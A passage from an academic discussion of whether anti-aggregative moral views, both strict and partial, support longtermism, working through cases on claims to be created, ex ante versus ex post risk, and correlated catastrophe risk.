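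Johann Frick defends a related view, the intuition of neutrality, on which the existence of an extra person is in itself neither good nor bad. He points out that we usually ignore future descendants when we decide how much to spend on road safety, although the people we save may have many. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we ignore the descendants who will have miserable lives as well as those who will have happy ones, which neutrality about happy lives cannot explain. They think a better explanation is that we know too little about these people to take them into account.

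They also argue that neutrality has a strange result if it applies only to happy lives. Suppose a thousand more people will live, 999 of them with lives worth 50 and one with a life worth −50. If the happy lives count for nothing and the miserable one counts as bad, adding this group makes the world worse. Mogensen's extended view avoids the similar result that creating the group would be wrong, because the happy lives can justify creating it even though they do not require us to.

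Beard and Kaczmarek's main argument draws on Parfit's idea that existence can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. Parfit begins with a case of harm, in which Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. This life would be bad for Sam, yet if he never existed, there would be no Sam for whom that was better. The suffering is bad in itself, not because Sam would otherwise have been better off. Parfit argues that the same must hold for happiness, so a good life benefits the person who lives it even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He calls this an existential benefit.

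This gives Parfit a different explanation of Clare's case. If Clare conceives now, she gives Adam forty years of life, but if she waits, she gives Beth eighty. Conceiving now isn't worse for anyone, but it is less good for people than waiting would be.

Beard and Kaczmarek infer that possible people can have claims. People have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens, so a principle that lets us withhold an existential benefit fails to serve the interests of those who would have received it. Beard and Kaczmarek treat claims to existential benefits as a separate kind, which may rank below existing people's claims to be made better off. They do not say that non-existence is a neutral state in which people are worse off than they would be if they lived. That view would put everyone we fail to create in the same position as someone we force to live a neutral life.

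Ranking these claims lower answers part of Finneron-Burns's warning about everyday acts. Failing to satisfy a claim is not always wrong, as when we can save only one of two drowning people. But the person we do not save exists, so we could explain our choice to them. If Sarah has no child, there is nobody to whom she could owe an explanation. A claim to be created would be peculiar, because its holder exists only if we satisfy it. Sam's claim not to have a life of suffering is different, because if we create Sam, he will exist and could complain.

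Parfit's remarks support the view that we have a reason to create happy people better than the view that those people have a claim to be created. He observes that people we create may have reason to be grateful to us, while people we don't create have no reason for regret. Gratitude doesn't imply a claim, since we are often grateful for gifts we had no claim to. Parfit concludes that benefiting people matters morally, as does not wronging them, but he sets aside which acts are wrong, and he died before he could return to that question. Existential benefits therefore give us a reason to create happy people. To turn that reason into a claim, contractualists would have to let people object on behalf of a life that nobody ends up living. Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists can do this, but concede that contractualists can also legitimately deny that possible people have claims.

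Floris (2026) notes that philosophers have mostly treated longtermism as an undirected duty, a duty to do good that we owe to nobody in particular. A reason to create happy people could support a duty of that kind. But an anti-aggregationist could not use rules for comparing claims, such as Voorhoeve's, to weigh such a reason against a present person's claim.

### Standing without strength

Giving future people standing means that we compare their claims with other people's, but it doesn't determine how strong those claims are. Curran assumes, for the sake of argument, that future people have the same sort of complaints about their well-being as people alive now. Curran also sets the non-identity problem aside and supposes the size of the future population is fixed, so nobody's claim is a claim to be created. Even on these assumptions, Curran finds future people's claims very weak, because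 we can do so little to improve any one person's prospects. If that is right, an anti-aggregationist can reject a duty to put such improvements first without deciding whether Clare wrongs Adam.

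## Future lives against present lives when the outcome is certain

Curran's argument depends on how little we can do for any one future person. To see what anti-aggregative views imply without that limit, we can suppose that we know exactly what each option would do and, for now, that the same future people will exist whatever we choose. Any remaining conflict with longtermism must then come from the size and number of the claims on each side.

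### Ten deaths now or a thousand later

Suppose a fund can pay for only one of two projects. One will save ten people who would otherwise die this year. The other will seal a store of poison that would otherwise kill a thousand people two centuries from now.

Everyone has a claim to escape death, so all the claims are relevant to one another. If each has a strength of 100, the present claims sum to 1,000 and the future claims to 100,000, so under Voorhoeve's rule we should seal the poison. The answer would be the same if the thousand future people faced quadriplegia instead. When people live makes no difference unless we give later people's claims less weight. Heikkinen assumes that anti-aggregationists do not do this, since it would be a separate and more basic objection to longtermism.

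Partial aggregationists therefore have no quarrel with longtermists about a case like this. They agree that we have a duty to save the thousand.

Such cases may be rare. Curran concedes that the argument against longtermism does not apply to leaving money in trust, which might help future people with high probability. If a fund grew 2 per cent a year faster than the cost of saving a life, a donation that could save ten people today could save a thousand in about 233 years. But thieves, governments or careless trustees might empty a real fund long before then. Heikkinen doubts that many longtermist projects are like this, but grants that nothing in the logic of strong longtermism limits it to small claims.

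### Equal claims without adding

A strict non-aggregationist satisfies the strongest claim, but in the choice between the ten and the thousand, no claim is stronger than any other. Philosophers who reject adding claims together disagree about what to do in such cases.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from a case John Taurek published in 1977. Six people will die without a drug. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each, while the sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek argues that saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, but that nobody would gain five lives. He concludes that saving the five is not better in any further sense.

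Weyma Lübbe, another critic of aggregation, infers that we should toss a coin, because 50 per cent is the highest chance of survival that we can give all six equally. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, counts Taurek among those who think we may simply choose the smaller group, and says the many readers who think he also required a lottery are mistaken. Other philosophers defend weighted lotteries, for example drawing a name from everyone at risk and saving that person's whole group. The table applies these rules to the ten and the thousand.

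| Rule | Chance of survival for each of the ten | Chance of survival for each of the thousand | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Draw one of the 1,010 names | About 1% | About 99% | About 20 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 505 |

A coin toss would undermine the argument from vast numbers, because the ten would still have a 50 per cent chance even if the poison threatened a trillion people. But it wouldn't put the present first either, since someone who followed Lübbe's rule would resolve about half of all such conflicts in favour of the future.

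The future's share could be even larger, because under this rule the chances depend on the number of competing groups. Suppose that a single supply of medicine could save ten people now or ten people in any one of the next 99 centuries. The highest equal chance we can give everyone is 1 per cent, so the medicine has a 99 per cent chance of going to a future group. Now suppose that we can save either the present group or all 99 future groups together. The present group's chance rises to 50 per cent, even though using the medicine in the future would now save 990 people instead of ten. This is an awkward result for a rule that is supposed to express equal concern for everyone.

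Moreno suggests that we may not need a lottery when we can divide our resources, since a donor can split money according to the strength of people's claims. People choosing a career often can't divide their resources this way. Moreno also admits that working out who belongs in a lottery across all of time may be at least as hard as predicting which option has the best consequences.

Moreno supports equal chances by pointing to organ transplants. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, gives patients who need several organs the same chance as those who need one, even though the organs could save more people if they were divided among patients who need only one. Henning has no objection to such policies if the people affected helped to establish them democratically, but accepting them on that condition is compatible with saving the larger group when people have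 made no such choice.

People may also agree in advance to save the larger group. If Taurek's six patients did not yet know who would need the full dose, a policy of saving the five would give each a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in two under a coin toss, so each could accept the policy for their own sake. Moreno argues that we cannot justify putting the future first in this way, because people alive today know that they would be in the smaller group, and people who are not yet born cannot agree to anything. Non-aggregationists need not accept that we can settle a conflict between real people by imagining what people would agree to if they did not know when they would live.

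A coin toss becomes harder to accept as the difference in numbers grows. Moreno concedes that denying that 10,000 fatal car accidents are worse than one seems very counterintuitive. Some non-aggregationists have therefore looked for a way to save the greater number without adding, and Curran cites Frances Kamm and Scanlon to support the view that contractualists may, and perhaps must, do so.

Henning explains Kamm's argument with a case in which A is starving on one island, B and C are starving on another, and a lifeboat can reach only one island. A's claim and B's balance each other. C's claim is left unbalanced, so it tips the decision towards the second island. In the same way, the claims of ten of the thousand future people would balance those of the ten present people, leaving another 990 in favour of saving the future people. This seems to justify saving the larger group without adding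 up claims.

Michael Otsuka objects that if we compare claims one against one, A's claim ties with B's and also with C's. C's claim breaks the tie only if we keep counting B's alongside it, which amounts to adding the two. Henning finds this convincing and notes that Kamm later agreed that the argument is open to this objection.

Henning proposes a vote instead. Everyone whose life is at stake has a claim to a say in the decision, and giving each person one vote respects these claims equally. If everyone votes to be saved, the larger group wins. We count votes to share power equally, not to measure total benefit. Henning applies this only to rescues, not to harming some people to help others. To extend it to people who do not exist yet, we would have to work out how they would vote, and a thousand people who wanted to live would outvote ten.

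On any of these views, the ten people alive now do not take priority. At best, they get an even chance, or we are free to choose them.

### Lisa's Choice

The conflict returns when the future people have less to lose. In a case Heikkinen calls Lisa's Choice, Lisa must spend a million dollars from a will on medical treatment in the United States. She can pay for a treatment that will save one person's life, or set up a foundation to treat minor ailments. With careful investment, the foundation will last for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people.

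If the claim to escape death has a strength of 100 and the claim to be cured of a minor ailment has a strength of 0.001, the million ailment claims sum to 1,000. A full aggregationist will therefore set up the foundation, and would do so for any number of patients above 100,000. An anti-aggregationist of either kind will save the one person, because the ailments are too slight to be relevant to a death, and would do the same even if the foundation lasted for a million years and treated everyone who lived in that time.

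Heikkinen thinks a strong longtermist would clearly choose the foundation. This is less clear on Greaves and MacAskill's revised definition, which mainly covers choices between causes of any kind, because the will restricts Lisa to medicine. A few centuries is also a short time by longtermist standards. Heikkinen replies that the case illustrates a general structure. For instance, we might spread good values or improve people's reasoning, giving every later generation a small but reliable benefit while someone we could have saved dies.

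Curran discusses a similar proposal, which is to speed up progress so that humanity reaches each level of well-being a few years sooner. Funding research or public health might do this fairly reliably. But Curran expects that bringing progress forward by five years would benefit each person only slightly, so each person's claim would be weak even if the benefit were certain.

Anti-aggregationists object to adding benefits across people but not within one life, so a small improvement on every day of an eighty-year life may count as a substantial benefit to the person who lives it. If that benefit were large enough to be relevant to a death, progress would be less like Lisa's foundation and more like the project that saves a thousand people.

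The conflict in Lisa's Choice does not depend on when people live. If the million patients were all alive today, an anti-aggregationist would still save the one person. And if the foundation could instead cure enough people of serious illnesses, a partial aggregationist would tell Lisa to set it up, however far in the future those people lived.

### One life now or many new ones

In the cases so far, the future people would have existed whatever we chose. Suppose instead that we can either save a forty-year-old, who would then live to eighty, or ensure that a thousand additional people will each live eighty good years. Philosophers dispute whether merely possible people have claims, but suppose that they do.

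Heikkinen finds it plausible that being created benefits a person, though less than being freed from extreme poverty does. If so, humanity's survival resembles Lisa's foundation in reliably giving a vast number of people a moderate benefit. An anti-aggregationist might then consider preventing extinction much less important than relieving poverty, even without holding a person-affecting view. Heikkinen adds that denying that creation benefits people would not help longtermists, since we might then have only comparatively weak reasons to keep humanity going.

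For a strict non-aggregationist, it is enough that the claim to be created is weaker, but a partial aggregationist needs it to be too weak to count. Partial aggregationists ignore Lisa's minor ailments because these are trivial compared with a death, but a moderate benefit might count. Suppose the claim to escape death has a strength of 100, the claim to escape extreme poverty has a strength of 60, and the threshold is still one half. A claim to be created with a strength of 50 counts against both, one of 35 counts against poverty but not death, and one of 20 counts against neither. All three strengths are consistent with Heikkinen's ranking.

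It is also unclear why the benefit of being created should be moderate, since a good life includes everything good that will ever happen to a person. If we measure benefits in good years, creating someone provides eighty and saving the forty-year-old provides forty, so the claim to be created is twice as strong. Even someone who never adds claims together would then have to create one new person rather than save one existing person, which few people would accept.

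A defender of these claims must therefore give them less weight than their size suggests, as Beard and Kaczmarek are willing to do. There is some reason to do so, because the forty-year-old will lose the rest of their life, while someone who is never created loses nothing and is never badly off.

Suppose we multiply the eighty years by some fraction. The fraction must be less than a half, or a new person's claim to be created will be at least as strong as the forty-year-old's claim. It must be at least a quarter for the new person's claim to be relevant, since a quarter of eighty is twenty, which is half of forty. But if each such claim is at least twenty, three sum to at least sixty, and we must let the forty-year-old die to create three people.

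This result comes from Voorhoeve's rule, not from the particular ages. If relevant claims must be at least half as strong as the strongest one, three relevant claims will always outweigh it. If they need only be a hundredth as strong, 101 will. A partial aggregationist must therefore say either that no number of new lives can outweigh one death or, unless the threshold is extremely low, that a fairly small number can. Either way, it doesn't matter whether the future contains a million people or a hundred trillion.

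Voorhoeve's test, on which a weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it first, does not settle whether a claim to be created is relevant to a death. If saving a stranger meant that you would never have lived, most people would probably say that you could refuse, which suggests that the claim is relevant. But you already have a life, so you are likely to imagine never having lived as a kind of death, whereas a person who may never exist has no life to give up.

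It seems clearly wrong to let someone die so that three more people, or even a hundred, can be born. This supports Heikkinen's conclusion that anti-aggregationists should not let claims to be created outweigh a present person's life. But the better reason for that conclusion is that such claims are weak or peculiar, even though the benefit of being created may be very large.

### Where the strongest claims are

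Rejecting aggregation can also favour the future. Moreno argues that a non-aggregationist should look for the individual with the strongest claim, whenever that person lives. Like many others, Moreno treats the claims of the worse off as stronger, so raising someone from −20 to −10 may be more urgent than raising someone else from −10 to 0, even though both gain ten units.

Most people who will ever have claims on us probably will live in the future. Moreno infers that the person we could benefit most and the person with the worst life very probably will too. Suppose there are ten billion people now and 100 trillion to come, and each is equally likely to have the worst life. The chance that the person with the worst life is alive today is then about 1 in 10,000. The size of the future matters here even though we don't add up different people's claims, because a larger population is more likely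 to include extreme cases.

The assumption of equal likelihood is open to question. The worst lives may become less bad if progress continues, and some of the worst may already have been lived. There may also be a limit to how badly off a person can be. If millions of people are already near it, the worst-off future person will have only a slightly stronger claim than theirs. Always satisfying the strongest claim would still favour the future person. Moreno also considers a lottery that gives somewhat better odds to the person with the stronger claim, which might suit a case where one person faces a broken arm and another faces two. Such a lottery would leave people suffering today a substantial chance of help.

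The argument favours preventing suffering over increasing happiness. Many aggregationists think that suffering matters more than happiness of the same size, but unlike non-aggregationists, they can still let the happiness of enough people outweigh one person's agony. Heikkinen similarly suggests that longtermists who restrict themselves to future claims as serious as the strongest present ones might turn to what researchers call suffering risks and try to ensure that the very worst futures never happen. For an anti-aggregationist, the worst futures would be those in which individuals suffer most intensely, not those in which a trillion people have mild pain.

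Claims to escape such suffering, like Sam's claim in Parfit's example, avoid the main difficulty with claims to be created, because somebody will exist to complain if we ignore their claim. Curran likewise allows that even a small improvement in future people's lives may deserve extra weight if we expect those people to be very badly off.

Taken strictly, this priority has implications that many anti-aggregationists will dislike. Suppose we can either spare one future person decades of torture or save a million people alive now from death. The future person's claim has strength 300, and each present person's claim has strength 100. A non-aggregationist must prevent the torture and let the million die, and so must a partial aggregationist who counts only claims at least half as strong as the strongest. A low enough threshold would avoid this verdict, but it would also let smaller harms count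 against a death.

All this assumes that we can be sure of helping, and Moreno does not think the argument for favouring the future holds once we allow for our small chances of success. Heikkinen also questions what certainty would amount to. Even if we knew that future people would be spared intense suffering, we would not know who they were. We might describe our action as giving a certain benefit to whoever comes to exist, or as giving each of a vast number of possible people a tiny chance of that benefit. On the second description, each person's claim could be weak even though the good outcome was guaranteed.

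## Tiny improvements in each person's chances

The typical longtermist project slightly changes the odds of a good or bad future, and ex ante that slight change is all any one person gets from it. Curran uses a case called Catastrophic Risk to argue that anti-aggregationists must therefore rank most such projects below ordinary ways of helping people alive today.

### Arthur's choice

Arthur, a philanthropist, can afford one of two projects. He can pay to treat ten patients who have exhausted every other option. They will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all during their lifetimes, and his donation would reduce that risk to one in two million.

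| | Ten patients | 100 million citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death without Arthur's help | 100% | 0.0001% |
| Each person's risk with his help | Almost 0% | 0.00005% |
| Lives saved in expectation | About 10 | 50 |

Without the research, the expected number of deaths among the citizens is 100 (100 million × 1 in a million). With it, the number is 50. The expected total is therefore 100 deaths if Arthur treats the ten patients and 60, counting those patients, if he funds the research. Someone who adds up expected benefits will fund the research.

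If a claim to escape certain death has a strength of 100, each patient's ex ante claim is close to 100 and each citizen's is 0.00005, so a patient's claim is about two million times as strong as a citizen's. A strict non-aggregationist would have to pay for the treatment even if the country had 100 trillion inhabitants. According to Curran, this makes funding the research wrong, not merely optional.

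Curran argues that the strength of a claim depends on how much we can reduce a risk, not on how large the risk was to begin with. If Arthur's donation lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9.99995 per cent, each citizen would gain exactly as much as before, so the citizens' claims would be just as weak. Many of the risks that worry longtermists are much larger than one in a million, but Curran expects longtermist projects to produce small reductions whatever the initial risk, because we have so little control over the distant future.

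### Whether a tiny risk can count against a death

A partial aggregationist will add up the citizens' claims if they are relevant to the patients' claims. The citizens' total would then be 5,000 against the patients' 1,000, so the verdict depends on whether the citizens' claims are relevant. They are not if a relevant claim must be at least half as strong as the strongest one, but that threshold was only an illustration.

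Voorhoeve bases the relevance of a claim on how far people may favour themselves. From an impartial point of view, the stronger of two claims always matters more, but morality lets each of us give our own interests some extra weight. A weaker claim is relevant if we would put it ahead of the strongest competing claim if it were ours and we were as self-interested as morality permits. Someone who can use their own medicine either to avoid paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness may keep it, although giving it away would be admirable. Someone who would only avoid a headache may not keep it. Since even the person with the headache must agree that the stranger comes first, Voorhoeve's rule gives headaches no weight against a life.

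Voorhoeve limits this account to choices whose outcomes are certain. Curran extends it to risk with her Sacrifice Test. Under this test, a claim to avoid a lesser harm is relevant to another person's claim to avoid a worse one only if you would be permitted to let that person suffer the worse harm rather than suffer the lesser one yourself.

Curran applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet on the other side of a road. Nobody else can help, and the child will probably die if Harry does nothing. He sees no traffic, but visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him as he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If so, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a claim to avoid a large one, and the 100 million citizens' claims don't count, just as claims to avoid headaches don't.

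Some people have told Curran that their judgement changes in a more abstract case, where you can save someone from choking only by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She gives more weight to judgements about everyday risks, because the theory is supposed to guide practice. She also argues that the usual motives for resisting aggregation apply here, since ex ante nobody experiences the sum of 100 million slight changes in prospects, just as nobody on the late train suffers the sum of the delays.

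It is hard to deny that Harry should cross the road to save the child. Full aggregationists agree, because a tiny chance of Harry's death is a much smaller loss than the child's probable death. His duty to cross is therefore equally good evidence that the risk counts but is outweighed and that it is irrelevant. We can ignore millions of similar risks only if they are irrelevant.

The step from one person to millions is plausible for headaches, because however many people have a headache, none of them suffers anything worse. It is less plausible for risks. Suppose we can save ten strangers only if 100 million people each swallow a pill, and each pill has a separate five-in-ten-million chance of killing the person who takes it. Any one of these people would have a duty to swallow a pill if that alone would save the ten. But if they all do so, about 50 of them will die, and almost certainly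 more than ten, so it is hard to believe that they all have a duty to take the pills. Someone could object, without appealing to their own safety, that about 50 people would die to save ten. The Sacrifice Test misses this objection because it covers only what each person may refuse for their own sake.

Someone who judges ex ante can reply that only each person's prospects matter, so the 50 deaths don't count further. This reply is consistent, but it means that Harry's duty supports the conclusion only if we already accept the ex ante perspective. The pill case also differs from Arthur's choice, where the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one.

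Brown (*Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, 2022) objects to the link between relevance and self-concern. On Voorhoeve's account, the more selfish we allow people to be, the more claims become relevant, so egoists should tend to favour aggregation. Brown calls this correlation spurious. In Arthur's case, the link would mean that if Harry were allowed to stay on the pavement, the citizens' claims might count and Arthur might have to let the patients die. It is odd that Arthur's duty to the patients should depend on how much danger Harry must face for a stranger.

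The Sacrifice Test excludes fewer risks than a threshold of one half would. Most people would probably say that Harry may refuse to run a 1 in 100 risk of death to save a stranger. If that makes such a risk relevant, a project that raised each person's chance of survival by one percentage point would give each of them a relevant claim with a strength of 1. Slightly more than 1,000 such claims would outweigh those of Arthur's ten patients. Partial aggregationists can therefore support reducing a risk of catastrophe if one project can reduce it enough, whereas strict non-aggregationists would still put the patients first.

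### Why judge claims ex ante?

Heikkinen also judges claims ex ante and bases this on an argument by Johann Frick. In Heikkinen's simplified version, a disease will kill a million children unless we give them all the same vaccine. Vaccine A is 99 per cent effective, so 10,000 children will die, but we don't know which. Vaccine B always works against the disease but has a side effect that will kill 10,000 children with a certain gene, and we know who they are.

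Because 10,000 children die either way, an anti-aggregationist who judges ex post has no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other. Ex ante, each child with the gene has a 99 per cent chance of surviving under A and none under B, while each of the other 990,000 children is only one percentage point safer under B. The total gains are equal, at 9,900 expected lives on each side, but each child with the gene has a claim 99 times as strong. We should therefore choose A, and most people would probably agree.

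Vaccine B kills children, which complicates the example because many people think killing is worse than failing to save. In Frick's own version, which Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the corresponding vaccine fails to protect 1,000 identified children. That vaccine still seems worse than one that leaves every child with a 0.1 per cent risk.

Another of Frick's arguments starts with a single child, Ann. She can have either a vaccine that will certainly save her but paralyse one of her legs, or a vaccine that has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving her healthy and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, in which case she will die. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to Ann and the risky one 9.99, so if we care only about Ann we should choose the risky one. The same reasoning applies to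 each of a million children in Ann's position. We should give them all the risky vaccine, although about 1,000 will die, because we can tell every child that we did what was best for them given what we knew. A non-aggregationist who judges ex post must give them the safe one, since someone will almost certainly die otherwise.

These are good reasons to care about people's prospects, but they don't show that Arthur should treat the patients. Ann's case involves no conflict, because the risky vaccine is in every child's interest. In the choice between A and B, the same number of children die either way. Arthur's options, by contrast, benefit different people and save different numbers of people in expectation.

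The vaccine case comes closer to Arthur's choice if we suppose that A is only 95 per cent effective. About 50,000 children will then die under A and 10,000 under B, the same five-to-one ratio as in Arthur's case. The children with the gene still have by far the strongest claims, since A improves their chances by 95 percentage points while B improves the others' chances by only five. A non-aggregationist must therefore still choose A, even though about 40,000 more children will die than under B. That verdict is much harder to accept than the original one.

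Rüger objects that, when we judge ex ante, ignorance alone can change what we owe people. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of much heavier glass. We must tell the villain either to shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or to shoot at the others, which will leave 25 people slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If we refuse to choose, everyone dies. If we can see who is in the ordinary box, a contractualist must save that person. But if the boxes are opaque and any hostage could be in any box, shooting at the ordinary one gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the alternative, so ex ante we must let the person in that box die.

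Rüger regards this as the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid, because we let one person die to spare many others a minor harm. A defender can reply that every hostage would have chosen this policy for their own sake. But somebody is already in the ordinary box and will die only because we don't know who they are.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) proposes discounting claims by objective risk rather than by how likely the harm seems on our evidence. The person in the ordinary box would then presumably have an undiscounted claim. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the level of basic physics and thinks moral theories shouldn't depend on them.

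### Sarah's Choice and the medium term

Heikkinen applies the ex ante perspective to charity in a case called Sarah's Choice. Sarah has a million dollars and wants to improve the world as much as she can. She can give it to GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to extremely poor families, and improve the lives of about a thousand households. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Heikkinen describes as doing fundamental research on AI, and have a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of an extremely large number of future people.

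Heikkinen assumes that the second donation has more expected value, so longtermists will recommend it. But the poor households have much stronger claims, because they will certainly benefit, while each future person gets only a tiny chance of a comparable benefit. Heikkinen concludes that on the most plausible anti-aggregative views, Sarah should give to GiveDirectly. This follows directly for strict non-aggregationists, but partial aggregationists also need something like Curran's test to explain why the future people's claims don't count.

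Moreno reaches a similar conclusion once she takes probability into account, although she found the strongest claims in the far future when she left it out. Suppose we can either reduce A's risk of death by 0.00001 or save B from paraplegia for certain. A has more to lose, but Moreno thinks B should come first because we can do much more for B.

There is presumably a limit to how much one person can suffer, but our chance of helping them can be arbitrarily small. If a claim to escape death has a strength of 100, a future person in agony might have a claim of 300. With a 40 per cent chance of helping them, we would discount their claim to 120, which is still stronger than the claim to escape death. With a one-in-a-million chance, we would discount it to 0.0003.

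Moreno therefore suspects that there is a "sweet spot" between the present and the far future. More people will live in the next few centuries than are alive now, so those future people will probably have some of the strongest claims, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them. She concludes that non-aggregationists should focus on the near and medium term. They can also support work on extinction risks that we have a good enough chance of reducing, though less strongly than longtermists do.

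From a strictly ex ante perspective, even the medium term looks less promising than this. We don't know who will be worst off in 200 years, so a project that would certainly help the worst-off person then might give each particular person only a tiny chance of benefiting. Moreno considers both perspectives, and her case for the medium term is stronger if a claim can belong to "the worst-off person", whoever that turns out to be.

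### Two missiles

The same feature of the ex ante perspective leads to a serious objection. Suppose two missiles are in flight and we can stop only one. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a large field. The other will kill exactly 1,000 people in a large city, but we don't know which city or which people.

Suppose the second missile would kill 1,000 of 100 million city-dwellers, each of whom has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the victims. If Bob's claim has a strength of 100, each city-dweller's claim has a strength of 0.001. A non-aggregationist who judges ex ante must save Bob and let the 1,000 die. A partial aggregationist must do the same if a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is too small to be relevant to a death, as Risky Rescue suggests.

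Almost everyone would stop the second missile. If we don't, 1,000 people will certainly die, whereas the AI catastrophe might not happen. The ex ante verdict also depends on facts that seem irrelevant. If the missile were heading for a town of exactly 1,000 people, each of them would have a claim as strong as Bob's, and a partial aggregationist would save the town. If we add people whom the missile could hit but probably won't, everyone's claim weakens, even though the same number of people will die.

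Strict non-aggregationists would have to save Bob even if the second missile were far more destructive. If it were going to kill 50 million of the 100 million city-dwellers, each would have a 50 per cent chance of dying, and Bob's claim would still be twice as strong as any of theirs. Partial aggregationists avoid this extreme result, since nobody has to accept a 50 per cent risk of death to save a stranger, but they still have to save Bob from the original missile.

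Steuwer's proposal might give the right answer if the missile's course is already fixed, because 1,000 people may then be objectively certain to die, even though we don't know who they are. But if the target still depends on chance, each person's claim remains weak.

### When claims are only part of morality

Frick recognises the problem. In one of his cases, as Rüger describes it, a miner called Jones is trapped underground and will die unless we rescue him. For the same money, we could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save two lives in expectation. Frick thinks we should rescue Jones, because his claim is much stronger than any future miner's. But with 1,000 future miners, the same reduction in risk would save 20 lives in expectation. Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" here, and that at some number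 of expected deaths we should let Jones die.

Frick therefore proposes a pluralist view, on which whether an act is right depends only partly on who has the strongest claim. It also depends on the act's effects on people's well-being in general, including a much greater loss of life. This explains why we should stop the missile that will kill 1,000 people, even though Bob has the strongest claim. John (2014) similarly argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

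Rüger calls this move ad hoc. If Frick can appeal to overall well-being whenever comparing individual claims leads to the wrong conclusion, so can someone who judges ex post, and it becomes unclear what contractualism contributes. Rüger also points out that pluralism doesn't help with the glass boxes. Sparing 25 people a loss of 0.5 units each saves 12.5 units in total, more than the 10 units at stake for the person who would die, so total well-being also counts in favour of letting that person die.

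Needing more than one principle is not a fatal defect, since most people think that both fairness and the number of deaths matter. But without knowing how to weigh these principles, we can't tell whether pluralists should be longtermists. For example, in a footnote on Sarah's Choice, Heikkinen accepts Frick's pluralism and stipulates that the AI donation has more expected value than the cash transfers, "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". Strong longtermists, however, think the difference is often overwhelming.

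Suppose a pluralist would let one identified person die only if that saved more than 20 lives in expectation. Arthur's research saves only five lives in expectation for each patient who dies, so he should still treat the patients. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves a million lives in expectation, or 100,000 for each of Arthur's patients. Even a pluralist who required 1,000 expected lives for each identified person would have to reduce the risk of extinction, provided that future lives count in the same way as the miners' lives.

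A pluralist can deny that they do. Nearly all of the million would otherwise never exist, and failing to create someone is not a loss of life in the ordinary sense. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation, or eight for each patient. Under the 20-to-one rule, Arthur should then treat the patients. But this reply doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would leave 100 trillion future people alive and miserable, because those people would exist whether or not we prevented their misery.

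Another possible reply is that large numbers should outweigh a strong claim only when we can be confident that many people will actually die. Neglecting the safety of 1,000 future miners will almost certainly kill several of them, and the second missile will certainly kill 1,000 people. By contrast, a project that reduces the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* offers a contractualist reason for this restriction. Only actual people can object to a principle, so a standpoint that we know somebody occupies should take priority over one that may belong to nobody. We know that the second missile will have victims, but an AI catastrophe may never have any. But this restriction depends on more than each person's prospects, because a one-in-a-million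 risk is the same for the person who bears it whether the deaths would come separately or all at once.

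## Catastrophes that strike everyone or no one

Judged ex ante, each person has only a very weak claim to most longtermist projects, because the projects do so little to improve anyone's chances. Longtermists who want to avoid this result without accepting full aggregation can judge ex post instead. The case of the two missiles shows why this is attractive. Ex post, what matters is that 1,000 people will die unless we stop the second missile, and we don't need to know who they are. Similarly, if a project will save somebody's life a thousand years from now, that person has a strong claim to it, whoever they turn out to be.

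Curran agrees that ex post reasoning supports some work for the far future, provided we can reasonably expect that work to prevent serious harm. But she argues that it doesn't support most attempts to prevent catastrophes, because the risks people face from a catastrophe are correlated. For example, the people in an asteroid's path will either all die or all survive, depending on whether it hits.

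### One risk in two forms

In a case that Curran calls Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk. One other patient already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999 per cent certain to cure him. We can afford the pills for everyone or the treatment, but not both.

If a claim to escape certain death has a strength of 100, the patient's ex ante claim is 99.999 and each other person's is 0.005. The strength of the ex post claims depends on how the risks are related.

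Suppose first that the risks are independent, so that one person's illness doesn't change the chance of anyone else's. The expected number of deaths without the pills is 5,000 (100 million × 0.00005), and the actual number will almost certainly be between 4,700 and 5,300. We can list the people who would die as the first victim, the second victim and so on, and discount each claim by the chance that there won't be that many. The first 4,700 claims keep nearly all their strength, the 5,000th keeps about half and the 5,300th almost none. For simplicity, Curran treats them as about 5,000 claims to escape death.

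A partial aggregationist will add up these claims, which come to about 500,000, and hand out the pills. For a strict non-aggregationist, the strongest claims on the two sides are practically equal. Curran thinks such ties allow us to save the greater number, and if so, we may hand out the pills.

Now suppose the risk is correlated, so that either all 100 million people develop the disease or none does. The expected number of deaths is still 5,000, but there is no outcome in which exactly 5,000 people die. There are now 100 million claims, each discounted by 99.995 per cent to a strength of 0.005, rather than 5,000 claims at nearly full strength.

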